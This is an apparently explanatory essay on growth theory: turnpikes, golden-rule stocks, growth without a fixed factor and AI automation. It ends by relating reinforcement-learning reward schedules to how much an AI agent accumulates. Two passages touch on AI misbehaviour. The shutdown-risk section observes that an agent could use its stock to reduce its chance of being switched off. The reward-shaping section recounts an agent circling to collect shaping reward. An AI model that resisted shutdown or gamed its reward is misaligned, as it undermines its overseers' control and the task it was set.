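In Shell's problem, the reward fixes the price of stock on the last day at w. If w = 2, the first 31 periods hardly change. The agent still saves everything for 5.5 periods and then keeps its stock at 8.5 units. For the last 19 periods, it saves all its output instead of stopping investment, and it finishes with 39.5 units, about twelve times as much as without the reward.

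The agent waits so long because stock added early wears away before the reward arrives. If it saves one more unit 19 periods before the end and reinvests what the unit produces, it has 0.885 units left at the end. The reward for these is worth 1.77 units of consumption, or 1 unit after discounting. Saving the extra unit at that date is therefore only just as good as consuming it, and at earlier dates saving beyond 8.5 units is worse than consuming.

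Different rewards have the following effects on the same plan of 50 periods:

| Reward per unit of final stock | When the agent leaves the turnpike | What it does from then on | Final stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Period 31.2 | Invests nothing | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | Period 35.5 | Invests nothing | 4.1 |
| 1 | Never | Holds its stock | 8.5 |
| 2 | Period 31.0 | Saves everything | 39.5 |
| 5 | Period 14.4 | Saves everything | 59.1 |
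| 8.5 or more | It never settles there | Saves everything throughout | 66.5 |

A reward of 1 for the final stock matches the turnpike price, so the agent has no reason to leave the turnpike. Above that, each doubling of the reward lengthens the final burst of saving by roughly 12 periods, or somewhat more for smaller rewards. The length of that burst doesn't depend on the horizon, so a modest reward changes only the end of the plan. With w = 2 and a horizon of 500 periods, the agent holds 8.5 units for more than 475 periods and finishes with 39.5.

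A large enough reward for the final stock would remove the middle altogether, but the size it needs grows exponentially with the horizon. An agent that starts with 1 unit will save everything throughout only if the reward is at least about 8.5 units of consumption per unit of stock over 50 periods, 185 over 100 periods and 100,000 over 200. The agent discounts the reward by 3% a period. When its stock is close to the ceiling of 89.4, an extra unit also shrinks by 3.3% a period, since it produces less than it loses to wear. Over a long horizon, early saving therefore adds very little to the discounted reward.

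Curved utility makes the change less abrupt, but the effect of the final stock still fades quickly with distance from the end. With log utility and ρ = 0.03, raising the final stock by one unit raises the stock 20 periods earlier by about 0.10 and the stock 40 periods earlier by about 0.01.

Requiring a final stock has the same effect as rewarding it. An agent that must finish with 39.5 units, and gets nothing for them, follows the same plan as the agent with w = 2. *Guidance and Optimal Control of Free-Market Economies* (Burmeister and Dobell, 1972) applies this to a government elected for a fixed term on a promise to leave a given amount of capital. Instead of directing production, the government could keep its promise by announcing a price at which it will buy capital on the last day. It would also have to set the right price for consumption goods and the right interest rate, and the result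 assumes perfect markets.

Choosing the reward or the requirement is harder. Shell observed that a planner can't ignore the final stock, because there will be a period after the plan, but that any particular target is difficult to justify. He thought this difficulty was part of the appeal of plans without an end date. The turnpike makes the difficulty less serious for an agent with a long horizon, since a wrong target would affect only the closing phase.

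### Horizons too short for the turnpike

Shell's agent needs 5.5 periods to reach the turnpike and 18.8 to leave it, so with no final reward it gets there only if the horizon is at least 24.2 periods. On a shorter horizon, the opening phase runs straight into the closing one:

| Horizon | Periods of saving everything | Highest stock | Periods at the turnpike | Periods of consuming everything | Final stock |
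|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 0 | 15.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 25.8 | 18.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 75.8 | 18.8 | 3.3 |

With 3 periods, there is not enough time for even the very productive first units of new stock to make up for the consumption given up to build them, so the agent never invests. With 10 or 20, it builds up some stock but stops before reaching 8.5. Each added period changes the plan, so the agent has to take both the start and the end of the horizon into account from the first day.

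With curved utility there is no such sharp threshold. On a short horizon, the path in the phase diagram stays far from the crossing, and the effects of the start and the end overlap in the middle.

A high required final stock can leave the agent with no choice. An agent that starts with 1 unit and saves everything has 16.1 units after 10 periods. If it must finish with 16.1 units, saving everything is its only feasible plan, however much it values consumption. If it must finish with 20, no plan is feasible.

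Rewards for the final stock also influence the plan much more when the horizon is short. An agent that starts with 1 unit and has w = 2 needs 5.5 periods to reach the turnpike and 19 periods for its final phase of saving. If the horizon is 24.5 periods or less, these two phases fill all of it, and the agent saves everything throughout. Its plan is then identical to that of an agent that cares only about its final stock, even though it values consumption in every period.

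## Production without a fixed factor: growth with no golden-rule stock

In the common example, returns diminish because the agent can add machines but not labour. At a stock of 17.2, another machine adds only enough output to cover its own wear. If the agent could increase all its inputs in proportion, the thousandth machine would add as much as the first, and there would be no stock at which to stop accumulating.

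### When a golden-rule stock exists

With no growth of population or technology, an agent stops accumulating at the stock where f′(k*) = δ + ρ. Diminishing returns push f′(k) down as the stock grows, but they need not push it to zero. The floor b that it approaches is F(1, 0), the output of one unit of stock that works with no fixed factor at all, because a very large stock leaves each unit with almost none. As long as the first units of stock are productive enough to be worth having, two conditions follow:

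- A golden-rule stock exists if b < δ, so that a unit of stock on its own cannot make up for its own wear.
- A modified-golden-rule stock exists if b < δ + ρ.

In the common example, machines produce nothing without labour, so b is zero and both stocks exist. If b lies between δ and δ + ρ, a larger stock always lets an agent sustain more consumption, but an impatient agent still stops accumulating. If b is higher than δ + ρ, the agent never stops, even though it values consumption.

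### Constant returns to the stock

The simplest economy without a fixed factor has output Ak. Let A be 0.15, so that after wear of 0.05 each unit of stock earns a net return r of 0.10, however many units the agent holds. The accumulation equation becomes

dk/dt = rk − c

By the Keynes–Ramsey rule, consumption grows at (r − ρ)/θ. That rate never changes, because the return never changes. The stock has to grow at the same rate. If it grew more slowly, it would run out, and if it grew faster, the agent would pile up stock that it never consumes. The agent therefore consumes whatever is left over from the return:

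c/k = r − (r − ρ)/θ = (ρ − (1 − θ)r)/θ

Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, points out that such an economy has no approach phase. With no target stock to move towards, it expands at its long-run rate from the first day. At a discount rate of 0.03, the outcomes are:

| Agent | Growth rate of the stock | Share of the stock consumed each period | Stock after 50 periods, starting from 1 |
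|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 2 | 0.035 | 0.065 | 5.8 |
| θ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 33 |
| θ = 0.8 | 0.0875 | 0.0125 | 79 |
| Values only the final stock | 0.10 | 0 | 148 |

Each period, an agent's stock shrinks relative to the saver's by the fraction it consumes. The agent with log utility consumes 3% of its stock each period, so it holds 22% of what the saver holds after 50 periods and 5% after 100. With a fixed factor, the same two agents' stocks settle at 8.5 and 89.4, about a tenfold difference. Without one, both stocks grow without limit and the relative gap between them keeps widening.

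Curvature also matters more with constant returns, where it sets the permanent growth rate, than in the common example, where it affects only the speed of approach.

The stock does not always grow. If the discount rate equals the return of 0.10, the agent keeps its stock at the initial level. If the discount rate is 0.12, an agent with log utility runs its stock down by 2% a period.

### When no best plan exists

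As θ falls, the agent consumes a smaller share of its stock, and at θ = 0.7 the share reaches zero. Consumption should then grow at 0.07/0.7 = 0.10, the rate at which the stock grows if the agent consumes nothing. An agent that followed the rule would never consume, which is the worst plan available.

To see what has gone wrong, suppose that an agent always consumes a fixed share s of its stock. The stock grows at r − s, and the discounted utility it gets each period changes at the rate

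(1 − θ)(r − s) − ρ

At θ = 0.5 and s = 0.01, that rate is 0.015, so the total over an infinite horizon is infinite. The total is also infinite at s = 0.005, so the objective cannot rank the two plans, as with undiscounted utility. At θ = 0.7 exactly, every such total is finite, but halving the share always multiplies the total by about 1.6, so no share is best.

Rebelo's condition for total utility to be finite is ρ > (1 − θ)r. With r = 0.10 and ρ = 0.03, θ must be above 0.7. Any agent with θ of at least 1 and a positive discount rate meets the condition.

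A finite horizon always has a best plan. If the agent may finish with nothing, then with T − t periods left it consumes the share

a / (1 − e^(−a(T − t))), where a = (ρ − (1 − θ)r)/θ

For θ above 0.7, a is positive, and the share stays close to a until the end approaches. However long the horizon, with log utility, the stock grows until 12 periods before the end, and the agent then consumes all of it.

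For θ below 0.7, a is negative and the share stays close to zero instead, so the turnpike is the path of fastest growth even though the agent values only consumption. At θ = 0.5, an agent with 100 periods left consumes 0.07% of its stock a period, and the share does not reach 1% until 40 periods remain. Halfway through a horizon of 200 periods, the agent holds 98% of what a pure saver would.

### Stock that can replace labour

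An economy does not have to do without labour to grow for ever. Jones and Manuelli (1990), in *A Convex Model of Equilibrium Growth*, kept a fixed supply of labour and ordinary diminishing returns, and changed only one assumption, that the return on capital eventually falls to zero. Their simplest production function is f(k) = bk + g(k), where g is an ordinary function with diminishing returns. They proved that consumption grows without limit if

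β(b + 1 − δ) > 1

where β = 1/(1 + ρ) is the weight on next period's utility. This is the same as b > δ + ρ. Curvature does not appear in the condition. For the usual utility function, it affects only the speed, since consumption in the long run multiplies each period by the factor [β(b + 1 − δ)]^(1/θ).

Suppose that machines in the common example can also produce 0.15 units each without workers, so that output is k^(1/3) + 0.15k. An agent with log utility and a discount rate of 0.03 raises its consumption by 12% a period when its stock is 17.2, the old golden-rule level. Consumption growth falls to 7.3% at a stock of 1,000 and approaches 7%, the rate in the constant-return case. Labour's contribution to output, valued at what an extra worker would add, falls from 58% at a stock of 1 to 4% at a stock of 1,000. Jones and Manuelli show that capital's share is one in the limit.

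Their paper also shows that a high enough tax on the net return can stop growth and restore a steady state without any change in technology, because it lowers what the agent earns from saving. In this example any tax above 70% is enough, because it cuts the long-run return from 0.10 to less than 0.03. At 80%, the stock settles at 17.2.

Differences in patience also have a milder effect on the distribution of wealth when the economy keeps growing. In an economy that stops growing, the most patient household ends up with all the savings. Jones and Manuelli find that in a growing economy the least patient consumer's share still goes to zero, but its consumption grows without limit. With log utility and a return of 0.10, agents with discount rates of 0.03 and 0.05 increase their consumption by 7% and 5% a period, respectively.

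How easily machines must replace labour can be put as a number. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which producers raise the ratio of machines to workers when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines. The common example has an elasticity of 1. Its standard generalisation is

f(k) = (⅓k^s + ⅔)^(1/s), with s = 1 − 1/elasticity

At a discount rate of 0.03, it gives these results:

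| Elasticity of substitution | Floor b | Golden-rule stock | Modified-golden-rule stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| 1 (common example) | 0 | 17.2 | 8.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.037 | 1,885 | 77 |
| 1.7 | 0.069 | None | 1,290 |
| 2 | 0.111 | None | None |

An elasticity above 1 lets machines produce some output on their own, but it isn't enough to make growth endless. There is no longer a golden-rule stock once the elasticity reaches about 1.58, and no modified golden-rule stock once it reaches about 1.77. Just below these values the stocks are finite but very large, so an agent that will eventually stop accumulating may look for a long time like one that never will.

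Rebelo found that a fixed factor need not limit the stock, even if producers can't replace it. In his model, capital goods are made from capital alone, while making consumption goods also requires land. Perpetual growth requires only a "core" of capital goods whose production uses no fixed factor, directly or indirectly. If producing every capital good requires a fixed factor, growth dies out even when the agent saves everything.

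With land in the consumption sector, the stock grows at

(r − ρ)/(1 − α(1 − θ))

where α is the exponent on capital in making consumption goods. With α = 1/3, the stock of an agent with log utility still grows at 0.07, though its consumption grows at only 0.023. An agent with θ = 2 accumulates at 0.0525, faster than the 0.035 it would choose if consumption needed no land. Because land makes consumption rise more slowly than the stock, this agent gets less rich as it accumulates and has more reason to keep saving. So a shortage that affects only consumption can lead an agent to hold more.

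### Turnpikes in growing economies

An economy that grows without limit has no turnpike stock, but it can have a turnpike in the proportions of its stocks. For planners who value only the final stock, that turnpike is the von Neumann ray. For agents that value consumption, Jensen (2012) proved in *Global stability and the “turnpike” in optimal unbounded growth models* that if they discount future utility weakly enough, every optimal path eventually comes close to a balanced growth path and stays close to it. The theorem covers technologies with kinks, activities that yield several goods at once, and sectors that don't depend on one another. Jensen presents it as the union of growth theory and turnpike theory that McKenzie had called for in a 1998 lecture.

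This late turnpike requires weak discounting, but an optimal path may not exist if discounting is too weak. An agent with θ below 1 has no optimal path if its discount rate is (1 − θ)r or less.

The balanced path of an agent that consumes differs from the ray. In the economy of grain and tools, the ray has equal stocks and grows by 11% a period. If the agent eats grain, has log utility and counts next period's utility at 94.5% of this period's, its best balanced path grows by 5% a period. Each period the agent makes about 0.88 units of tools per unit of grain and eats about a tenth of the grain.

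In a growing economy with several types of consumer, the initial distribution of income can affect which types hold all the wealth in the far future. *Unbounded Growth with Heterogenous Consumers* (2006) shows this and also proves a turnpike theorem.

### AI as a substitute for labour

Economists who study artificial intelligence ask whether it would turn labour from a fixed factor into something an economy can produce. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the models. If machines can do everything that workers do, output is AK + BL, where A is roughly the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. This is Jones and Manuelli's case, with A as the floor on the marginal product of capital.

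The review also includes a model in which such machines exist from the start but are at first too expensive to use. An agent can spend its stock on equipment or on robots that each do one worker's job. As equipment accumulates, labour becomes more valuable, until a robot is worth its cost. In the common example, this happens once the stock exceeds half the cost of one robot. From then on the agent expands equipment and robots together, and the return on its stock stops falling.

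Whether the agent ever builds robots depends on its patience. At a discount rate of 0.03, an agent without robots stops accumulating at 8.5 units of capital, so it builds robots only if each costs less than 17 units. That cost limit falls to 6.6 units at a discount rate of 0.10 and rises to 34 without discounting. If a robot costs 10 units, the agent with a discount rate of 0.03 starts building them when its stock reaches 5, where the net return is 0.064. With log utility, its stock then grows by 3.4% a period for ever. If a robot cost 20 units, the same agent would settle at 8.5 and never build one.

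Partial automation has a different effect. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model AI as the latest stage of a process of automation more than 200 years old. They argue that what limits growth may be the work that is essential and hard to improve. Trammell and Korinek set out a version in which output requires many tasks and machines can do a share of them. If the tasks replace one another poorly (an elasticity of 0.5) and a unit of stock does as much work as a person, the common rates of wear and discounting give:

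| Share of tasks that machines can do | Most output per worker, however large the stock | Modified-golden-rule stock |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 6.1 |
| 90% | 100 | 237 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 25,200 |
| 100% | No limit | None |

Each further step of automation raises the stock at which the agent stops, and only the last one removes it.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that takes this last step by itself. Capital and labour may be complements at any given level of automation, but machines become able to do more tasks as data and capital accumulate. Accumulating only one of the two produces finite growth, while accumulating both produces full automation and unbounded output within a finite time. An observer of such an economy could learn little about whether a golden rule exists by measuring how well machines replace workers today.

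Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask whether automation can be financed without workers' savings. They treat AI as artificial labour, which does workers' tasks but which owners can accumulate like capital. Automation "breaks away" when the savings of the owners of capital and artificial labour cover all the investment it needs. More automation can help meet this condition even when it lowers output at the margin, because it shifts income towards those owners. Edhan and Hellman fix the share of each kind of income that people save, so they leave open whether owners who value consumption would choose to save that much. That depends on how the return compares with δ + ρ.

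Present economies appear to have a fixed factor. According to Trammell and Korinek (revised September 2025), the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is no higher than 1. They found no rise in the growth rate, and little sign that machines are building robots and computers fast enough to drive growth. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the years to 2030 as a period in which AI does a growing share of cognitive work and displaced workers move to other occupations. In the most modest of their three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. Full automation is therefore a hypothesis about a later period, though Trammell and Korinek argue that rising wages would eventually make it profitable if machines can do all work, whatever the cost.

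### Land, energy and matter

Other fixed factors remain even if labour is no longer one. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *The Economics of Transformative AI* describes capital and intelligent machines as factors an economy could accumulate "without bounds". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that industrial expansion by robots will meet no constraint until natural resources become scarce. They would become scarce at some point, and a golden rule would then return.

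Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in output below 5%. Their main model keeps this share constant, so that doubling the stock of machines on the same land raises output by a little less than double. Suppose that an economy without a need for labour starts with a net return of 0.10, and that its return falls only because resources are fixed:

| Resources' share of output | Modified golden rule (ρ = 0.03) | Golden rule | Stock of an agent that only saves |
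|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 times the starting stock | 243 times | 742 times |
| 10% | 537 times | 59,000 times | 169,000 times |
| 5% | 288,000 times | 3.5 billion times | 9.7 billion times |

A smaller resource share raises the golden-rule stock and increases the effect of discounting on the final stock. With labour as the fixed factor, the pure saver's final stock is about ten times that of the agent that discounts at 0.03. With a resource share of 5%, the ratio is about 34,000.

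Any agent would take a very long time to get near these figures. With a resource share of 5%, the pure saver multiplies its stock by 92 in 50 periods, compared with 148 when nothing is fixed. The discounting agent with log utility starts with consumption growth of 7% a period, and growth is still 5% when its stock is 17.5 times larger. Over such horizons the constant-return model is the better guide, even though a golden rule exists.

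The table probably overstates how far the stock could grow, because holding the resource share constant assumes that each machine can always work with less land and energy. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, by Trammell and Korinek's figures. If energy use had to rise in step with the stock, sunlight would limit the stock to a few thousand times its present size. At constant returns, the pure saver would reach 5,000 times its starting stock in 85 periods, the agent with log utility in 122 and the one with θ = 2 in 243. Matter looks like a weaker limit, because even the rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust and could be extracted with enough energy.

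Technical progress raises the limit. In Trammell and Korinek's model, long-run output growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the resource share. With a resource share of 5%, technical progress of 1% a year supports output growth of 20% a year, and the stock at which the agent would settle keeps rising ahead of the agent's actual stock.

A fixed factor also limits an economy more tightly than it limits any one agent. A small agent can hire workers, rent land or lend at the going interest rate, and its saving hardly affects that rate. Jones and Manuelli begin their explanation of growth with such an individual, who plans for rising consumption whenever the interest rate exceeds the individual's discount rate. The constant-return model with r as the interest rate therefore describes a small agent even in an economy that has a golden rule. If the interest rate stays above the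 agent's discount rate, the agent's stock grows until it is large enough to push the interest rate down.

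## Which AI reward schedules value consumption and which value stock

In a growth model, the economist chooses an objective and works out the plan. The developers of an AI agent choose its objective when they decide what earns a reward and when. Two reward schedules can look alike but value different things. For example, if two programs are rewarded every day, one for the growth of its portfolio and the other for the dividends it pays its owner, only the second has a reason to pay anything out.

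### From rewards to a discount rate

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a number, its reward, and training makes the actions that lead to higher rewards more likely. An episode is one complete run of a task. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1:

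return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The return corresponds to the planner's objective, the reward to the utility of one period and the episode to the horizon. A reward t steps away has the weight γᵗ, and utility t periods away has the weight e^(−ρt). If a step lasts one period, the two are equal when

ρ = −ln γ

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) use this conversion in *Why wait?* to treat growth theory and reinforcement learning as one kind of problem. At γ = 0.99, the discount rate is 0.01005 per step, and a reward loses half its weight in 69 steps. The rate of 0.03 in the common example corresponds to γ = 0.970.

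This discount rate is per step, so its effect depends on how long a step lasts. In the common example, an agent that values consumption and has γ = 0.99 settles at a stock of 13.1 if it takes one step a period. With ten steps a period, its discount rate is 0.10 a period and it settles at 3.3. With a hundred, it settles at 0.18.

This is easy to get wrong with language models, because a step can be a token or a turn. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as one token, which is a word or piece of a word. *GEM* (2025), a training environment for language-model agents, discounts by the turn. If a conversation has six turns and 1,200 tokens, with a single reward at the end, the reward keeps 94% of its weight at γ = 0.99 per turn but only about six millionths at γ = 0.99 per token.

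Yang and colleagues report that developers of language models usually set γ to 1, which is possible because every episode ends. This avoids the problem by making ρ zero. With that setting, an agent rewarded for consumption over a long episode would move toward the golden-rule stock of 17.2.

The form of the reward matters as much as γ. Tannira and Bettencourt solve a problem in which the agent takes an amount x from its stock at each step and the rest grows by a factor A. If the reward is ln x, the agent does best by taking a fraction 1 − γ of the stock at every step, whatever A is. At γ = 0.99 and A = 1.05, the agent takes 1% of its stock per step, and the stock still grows by about 4% per step.

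If the reward is x itself, the agent takes everything at once when γA is below 1 and always does better to wait when γA is above 1. With A = 1.05, the switch comes at γ of about 0.952. In an episode that ends, an agent with γA above 1 saves everything until the last step and then takes it all. Until that step, it accumulates exactly as an agent with a terminal-stock objective would, even though it values only consumption.

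### The risk of shutdown

An agent earns nothing after its operators switch it off, so it has a reason to give later rewards less weight, as does a planner who faces a risk of extinction. If the risk λ of stopping at each moment is constant and known, the probability that the agent is still running after time t is e^(−λt). *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) uses this to interpret the discount factor γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step, a common interpretation in reinforcement learning.

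When developers also apply a discount factor of their own, the two multiply. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent's effective discount factor is γ times its probability α of continuing. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the risk simply adds to the discount rate, and the modified golden rule becomes

f′(k) = δ + ρ + λ

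In the common example, adding a shutdown risk of 5% a period to a discount rate of 3% raises the right-hand side of the modified golden rule from 0.08 to 0.13. The stock falls from 8.5 to 4.1, and consumption falls from 1.62 to 1.40.

An agent that faces no risk also holds 4.1 units if it discounts at 8%, or if it discounts at 3% and its machines wear out at 10% a period. Someone who saw only the stock could not tell whether the agent was impatient, faced risk or had machines that wore out quickly. Tannira and Bettencourt give this as one reason why measured discount rates predict people's behaviour badly outside the laboratory.

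If the agent does not know its risk of being switched off, surviving is evidence that the risk is low. Suppose its first estimate averages 5% a period, with higher risks less likely than lower ones. By Tannira and Bettencourt's formula, with the simplest spread of possible risks, the estimate falls to 2.5% after 20 periods and 0.8% after 100. The agent would settle at a stock of 5.7 units if the estimate stayed at 2.5%, and 7.3 units if it stayed at 0.8%. An agent that had not been switched off would therefore build up its stock as it aged, with no change in what it values.

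The sum also assumes that the agent can't affect the risk. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons*, the chance of continuing depends on what the agent does, and a reward of one unit per step survived already gives it an incentive to survive. An agent that could use its stock to reduce the chance of shutdown would have a further reason to hold more of it.

Shutdown risk has a different effect on an agent that values only its final stock. If the operators count the stock it holds when they shut it down, the risk only makes the end date uncertain. Saving everything gives the largest possible stock at every date, so the agent still saves everything.

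### Paying for each step's gain

Suppose that at each step an agent earns the increase in its net worth W. Its rewards are W₁ − W₀, then W₂ − W₁, and so on. Without discounting, every amount except the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the return is

W_T − W₀

The agent can't change W₀, so this schedule is a terminal-stock objective even though the agent earns a reward at every step.

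With discounting the terms no longer cancel completely. Collecting them gives

return = γᵀW_T − W₀ + (1 − γ)(W₁ + γW₂ + … + γ^(T−1)W_T)

When the reward is the change in a stock, the discounted return equals the discounted final stock minus the initial stock, plus 1 − γ times the discounted sum of the stock after each step. For example, if net worth goes from 100 to 110, 99 and then 120, the rewards are 10, −11 and 21, which add up to 20. At γ = 0.9, their discounted sum is 10 − 9.9 + 17.01 = 17.11, and the formula also gives 87.48 − 100 + 29.63 = 17.11.

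The weights on W₁ to W_T add up to one, so the agent maximises a weighted average of its net worth after each step. At γ = 0.99, final net worth has 37% of the weight in an episode of 100 steps and 0.004% in an episode of 1,000, with the rest spread over the earlier steps.

The formula includes stocks but not consumption, and consumption can only reduce those stocks. In the common example, the agent therefore saves everything at any value of γ, and its stock approaches 89.4 units. A discount rate of 0.03 halves the stock of an agent that values consumption but does not affect this agent's stock.

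When the agent can grow in several ways, discounting can still change which one it chooses. If one investment adds 10 to its net worth now and another adds 12 after 20 steps, an agent with γ = 0.99 takes the 10, because 12 is worth only 9.8 after discounting. Without discounting, it would wait for the 12.

Trading programs commonly use this schedule. *FinRL Contests* (2025), a set of competitions for trading agents, defines the reward as the change in total asset value, meaning cash plus holdings at market prices. *Financial Context-Rich Strategy for Actor-Critic based Agents* (2026) also uses the change in asset value over each step in one version of its reward. *FinRL Contests* allows a penalty for risk as well, which does not cancel between steps because the agent incurs it whenever it takes a risky position, however much money it ends with.

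*AlphaZeroBeta* (2026) rewards its example agent at each step with the logarithm of the ratio between its current and previous net asset values. These rewards add up to the logarithm of final wealth over initial wealth, so the agent again values only what it has at the end, but it dislikes large gambles. Suppose an agent with 100 can choose between a certain 200 and an even chance of 50 or 400. An agent rewarded with plain gains takes the gamble, which averages 225. The agent with the logarithmic reward takes the 200, because it values the gamble the same as a certain amount of about 141.

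### Reward shaping and the last payment

Developers often use reward shaping, which adds small rewards along the way to help an agent learn a task whose real reward comes late. This can go wrong. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) retells a well-known example from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned extra reward for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles to collect that reward repeatedly. An agent that earned a reward for every rise in its net worth but lost nothing for a fall could also collect reward repeatedly by letting its wealth go up and down.

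Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of shaping that avoids this. The developer chooses a potential Φ, a number for every state the agent can be in, and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to each reward. Over an episode these additions collapse to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(initial state)

Riding in a circle now gains the agent nothing, because it loses the reward it earned for moving towards the goal when it moves away again. In a task without an end, the term with γᵀ goes to zero, so every plan from the same start receives the same total shaping reward, and the best plan is the same with or without shaping. No other form of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best plan unless one knows more about the task.

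A gain in net worth is almost a shaping reward with W as the potential:

W′ − W = (γW′ − W) + (1 − γ)W′

Here W is net worth before the step and W′ is net worth after it. The first bracket is the shaping reward. The remaining term rewards the agent for holding stock, at a rate of 1 − γ per step. In an endless task only that term affects behaviour, so rewarding an agent for its discounted gains in effect rewards it at every step in proportion to its net worth.

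Most episodes end, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential of the final state has to be zero, because no later step remains to subtract it. The last shaping reward is then negative and cancels whatever the agent has gained from the earlier ones.

Suppose a developer trains the linear-utility agent from the common example, which values consumption, and adds a shaping reward with a potential of 2 per unit of stock. If the developer sets the final potential to zero, the agent follows the same plan as it would without shaping and finishes a 50-period horizon with 3.3 units. If the developer forgets to do this, the shaping leaves a reward of 2 per unit of final stock, and the agent finishes with 39.5 units, as it would if the developer had meant to reward final stock.

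This mistake is easy to make when episodes have a time limit. The proofs in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) set the potential to zero when an episode reaches a terminal state, such as success or death. But when an episode ends because time runs out, the discounted potential of the last state stays in the total reward, so the agent keeps credit for the position it was in.

Shaping also makes frequent rewards weak evidence of what an agent values. *PGPO* (2026) uses differences in potential to credit individual actions of language-model agents whose only real reward comes at the end of a task. Such an agent gets a signal at every turn, but the signal is still meant to get the task done.

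### Stock that counts in itself

Some agents value both what they use and what they hold. Khan and Piazza make this point about forests, which people value standing as well as for their timber, so Khan and Piazza note that the state of the forest belongs in the planner's benefit function alongside the harvest. For the common example, let utility in each period be

ln c + β ln k

where β is the weight on the stock. One more unit of stock now brings a direct benefit as well as output. Measured in consumption, that benefit is βc/k a period, and the stock settles where

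f′(k) + βc/k = δ + ρ

At a discount rate of 0.03, the results are:

| Weight on stock β | Stock | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 1.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.5 | 1.68 |
| 0.3 | 17.2 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 32.8 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 55.2 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 75.2 | 0.46 |

As the weight on stock, β, increases, the stock rises towards 89.4 and consumption falls towards zero. At β = 0.3 the value placed on stock cancels the agent's impatience, so the agent holds the golden-rule stock. In this example, the weight needed for this is always ten times the discount rate, because the golden-rule stock is ten times golden-rule consumption. An agent with γ = 0.99 and one step a period needs a weight of 0.1, and an agent that does not discount accumulates more than the golden-rule stock with any positive weight.

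Beyond the golden rule, the agent holds more stock and consumes less forever. That would waste output if the agent valued only consumption, but this agent values the stock itself.

Without a fixed factor, a higher weight on stock, β, raises the stock's growth rate. With a net return of 0.10 and a discount rate of 0.03, the agent consumes a fraction 0.03/(1 + β) of its stock each period. Over 50 periods, the stock multiplies by 33 if β = 0, by 70 if β = 1, and by 148 if the agent consumes nothing.

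### Sorting the schedules

Most schedules can be classified by whether earning the reward leaves the agent with less than it would otherwise hold. If it does, the reward is for consumption in the growth model's sense, even if the agent gives up money or computing time. The table gives the stock each schedule leads to in the common example, with a discount rate of 0.03 and a long horizon.

| Schedule | What raises the return | Does earning it use up stock? | Stock the agent heads for |
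|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Passing a final check | As much as the task needs | Enough to pass |
| Final balance | Stock held at the end | No | 89.4 |
| Gain in net worth at each step | Stock held at each step | No | 89.4 |
| Dividends | Goods that leave the business | Yes | 8.5 |
| Engagement, from spending alone | Resources spent on users | Yes | 8.5 |
| Engagement, from spending and audience (β = 0.3) | Resources spent and stock held | Partly | 17.2 |

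**Task completion** is the usual schedule for language models. Yang and colleagues describe a reward that is zero at every step until the end, when the agent gets a single score based on, for example, whether the answer is correct or the code passes its tests. The agent may need resources to pass, but leftover resources earn no reward, so it has no reason to save or accumulate more than helps it pass. If more stock makes success more likely, it has some reason to gather more, but that reason weakens as success becomes nearly certain.

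Discounting gives such an agent a reason to finish sooner. *GEM* trained a small language model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, with a hint after each guess that the number was higher or lower. With a smaller γ, the model learned to finish in fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 turns needed when repeatedly halving the range. In a task that required a large stock, discounting would push the agent to accumulate as fast as it could until it had enough.

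**A final balance** is the plainest terminal-stock objective. *Vending-Bench* (2025) has a language model run a simulated vending machine, and its main score is net worth at the end. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 20 machines over 180 simulated days. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and is told to maximise its final cash plus the cost of all its unexpired goods. The agent's instructions also state that buying goods "is not by itself a gain or a loss". Rent, restocking visits and fees, which resemble the upkeep in von Neumann's model, reduce the total, and spending raises it only through later sales.

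How the score values leftover goods affects what the agent does at the end of the run. If only cash counted, the agent would sell off its stock and stop ordering once new goods could no longer reach a customer in time. Because the score counts unsold goods at cost, they are no loss, and the agent has less reason to wind the business down. All 15 runs in *AutoVend* ended above the starting sum. The best model averaged about 309,000 yuan, and the other four averaged less than the 211,000 of a simple rule-based program. The instructions state the objective in words, so these results don't show whether a trained agent pursues the reward that shaped it.

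A reward for **running profit** can value either consumption or stock, depending on where the money goes. Profit that stays in the business adds to net worth, and an agent rewarded for it saves everything. Rewarding revenue has the same effect, because a larger stock always produces more. An agent rewarded only for profit it sends to its owner values consumption with linear utility and stops building stock at 8.5 units.

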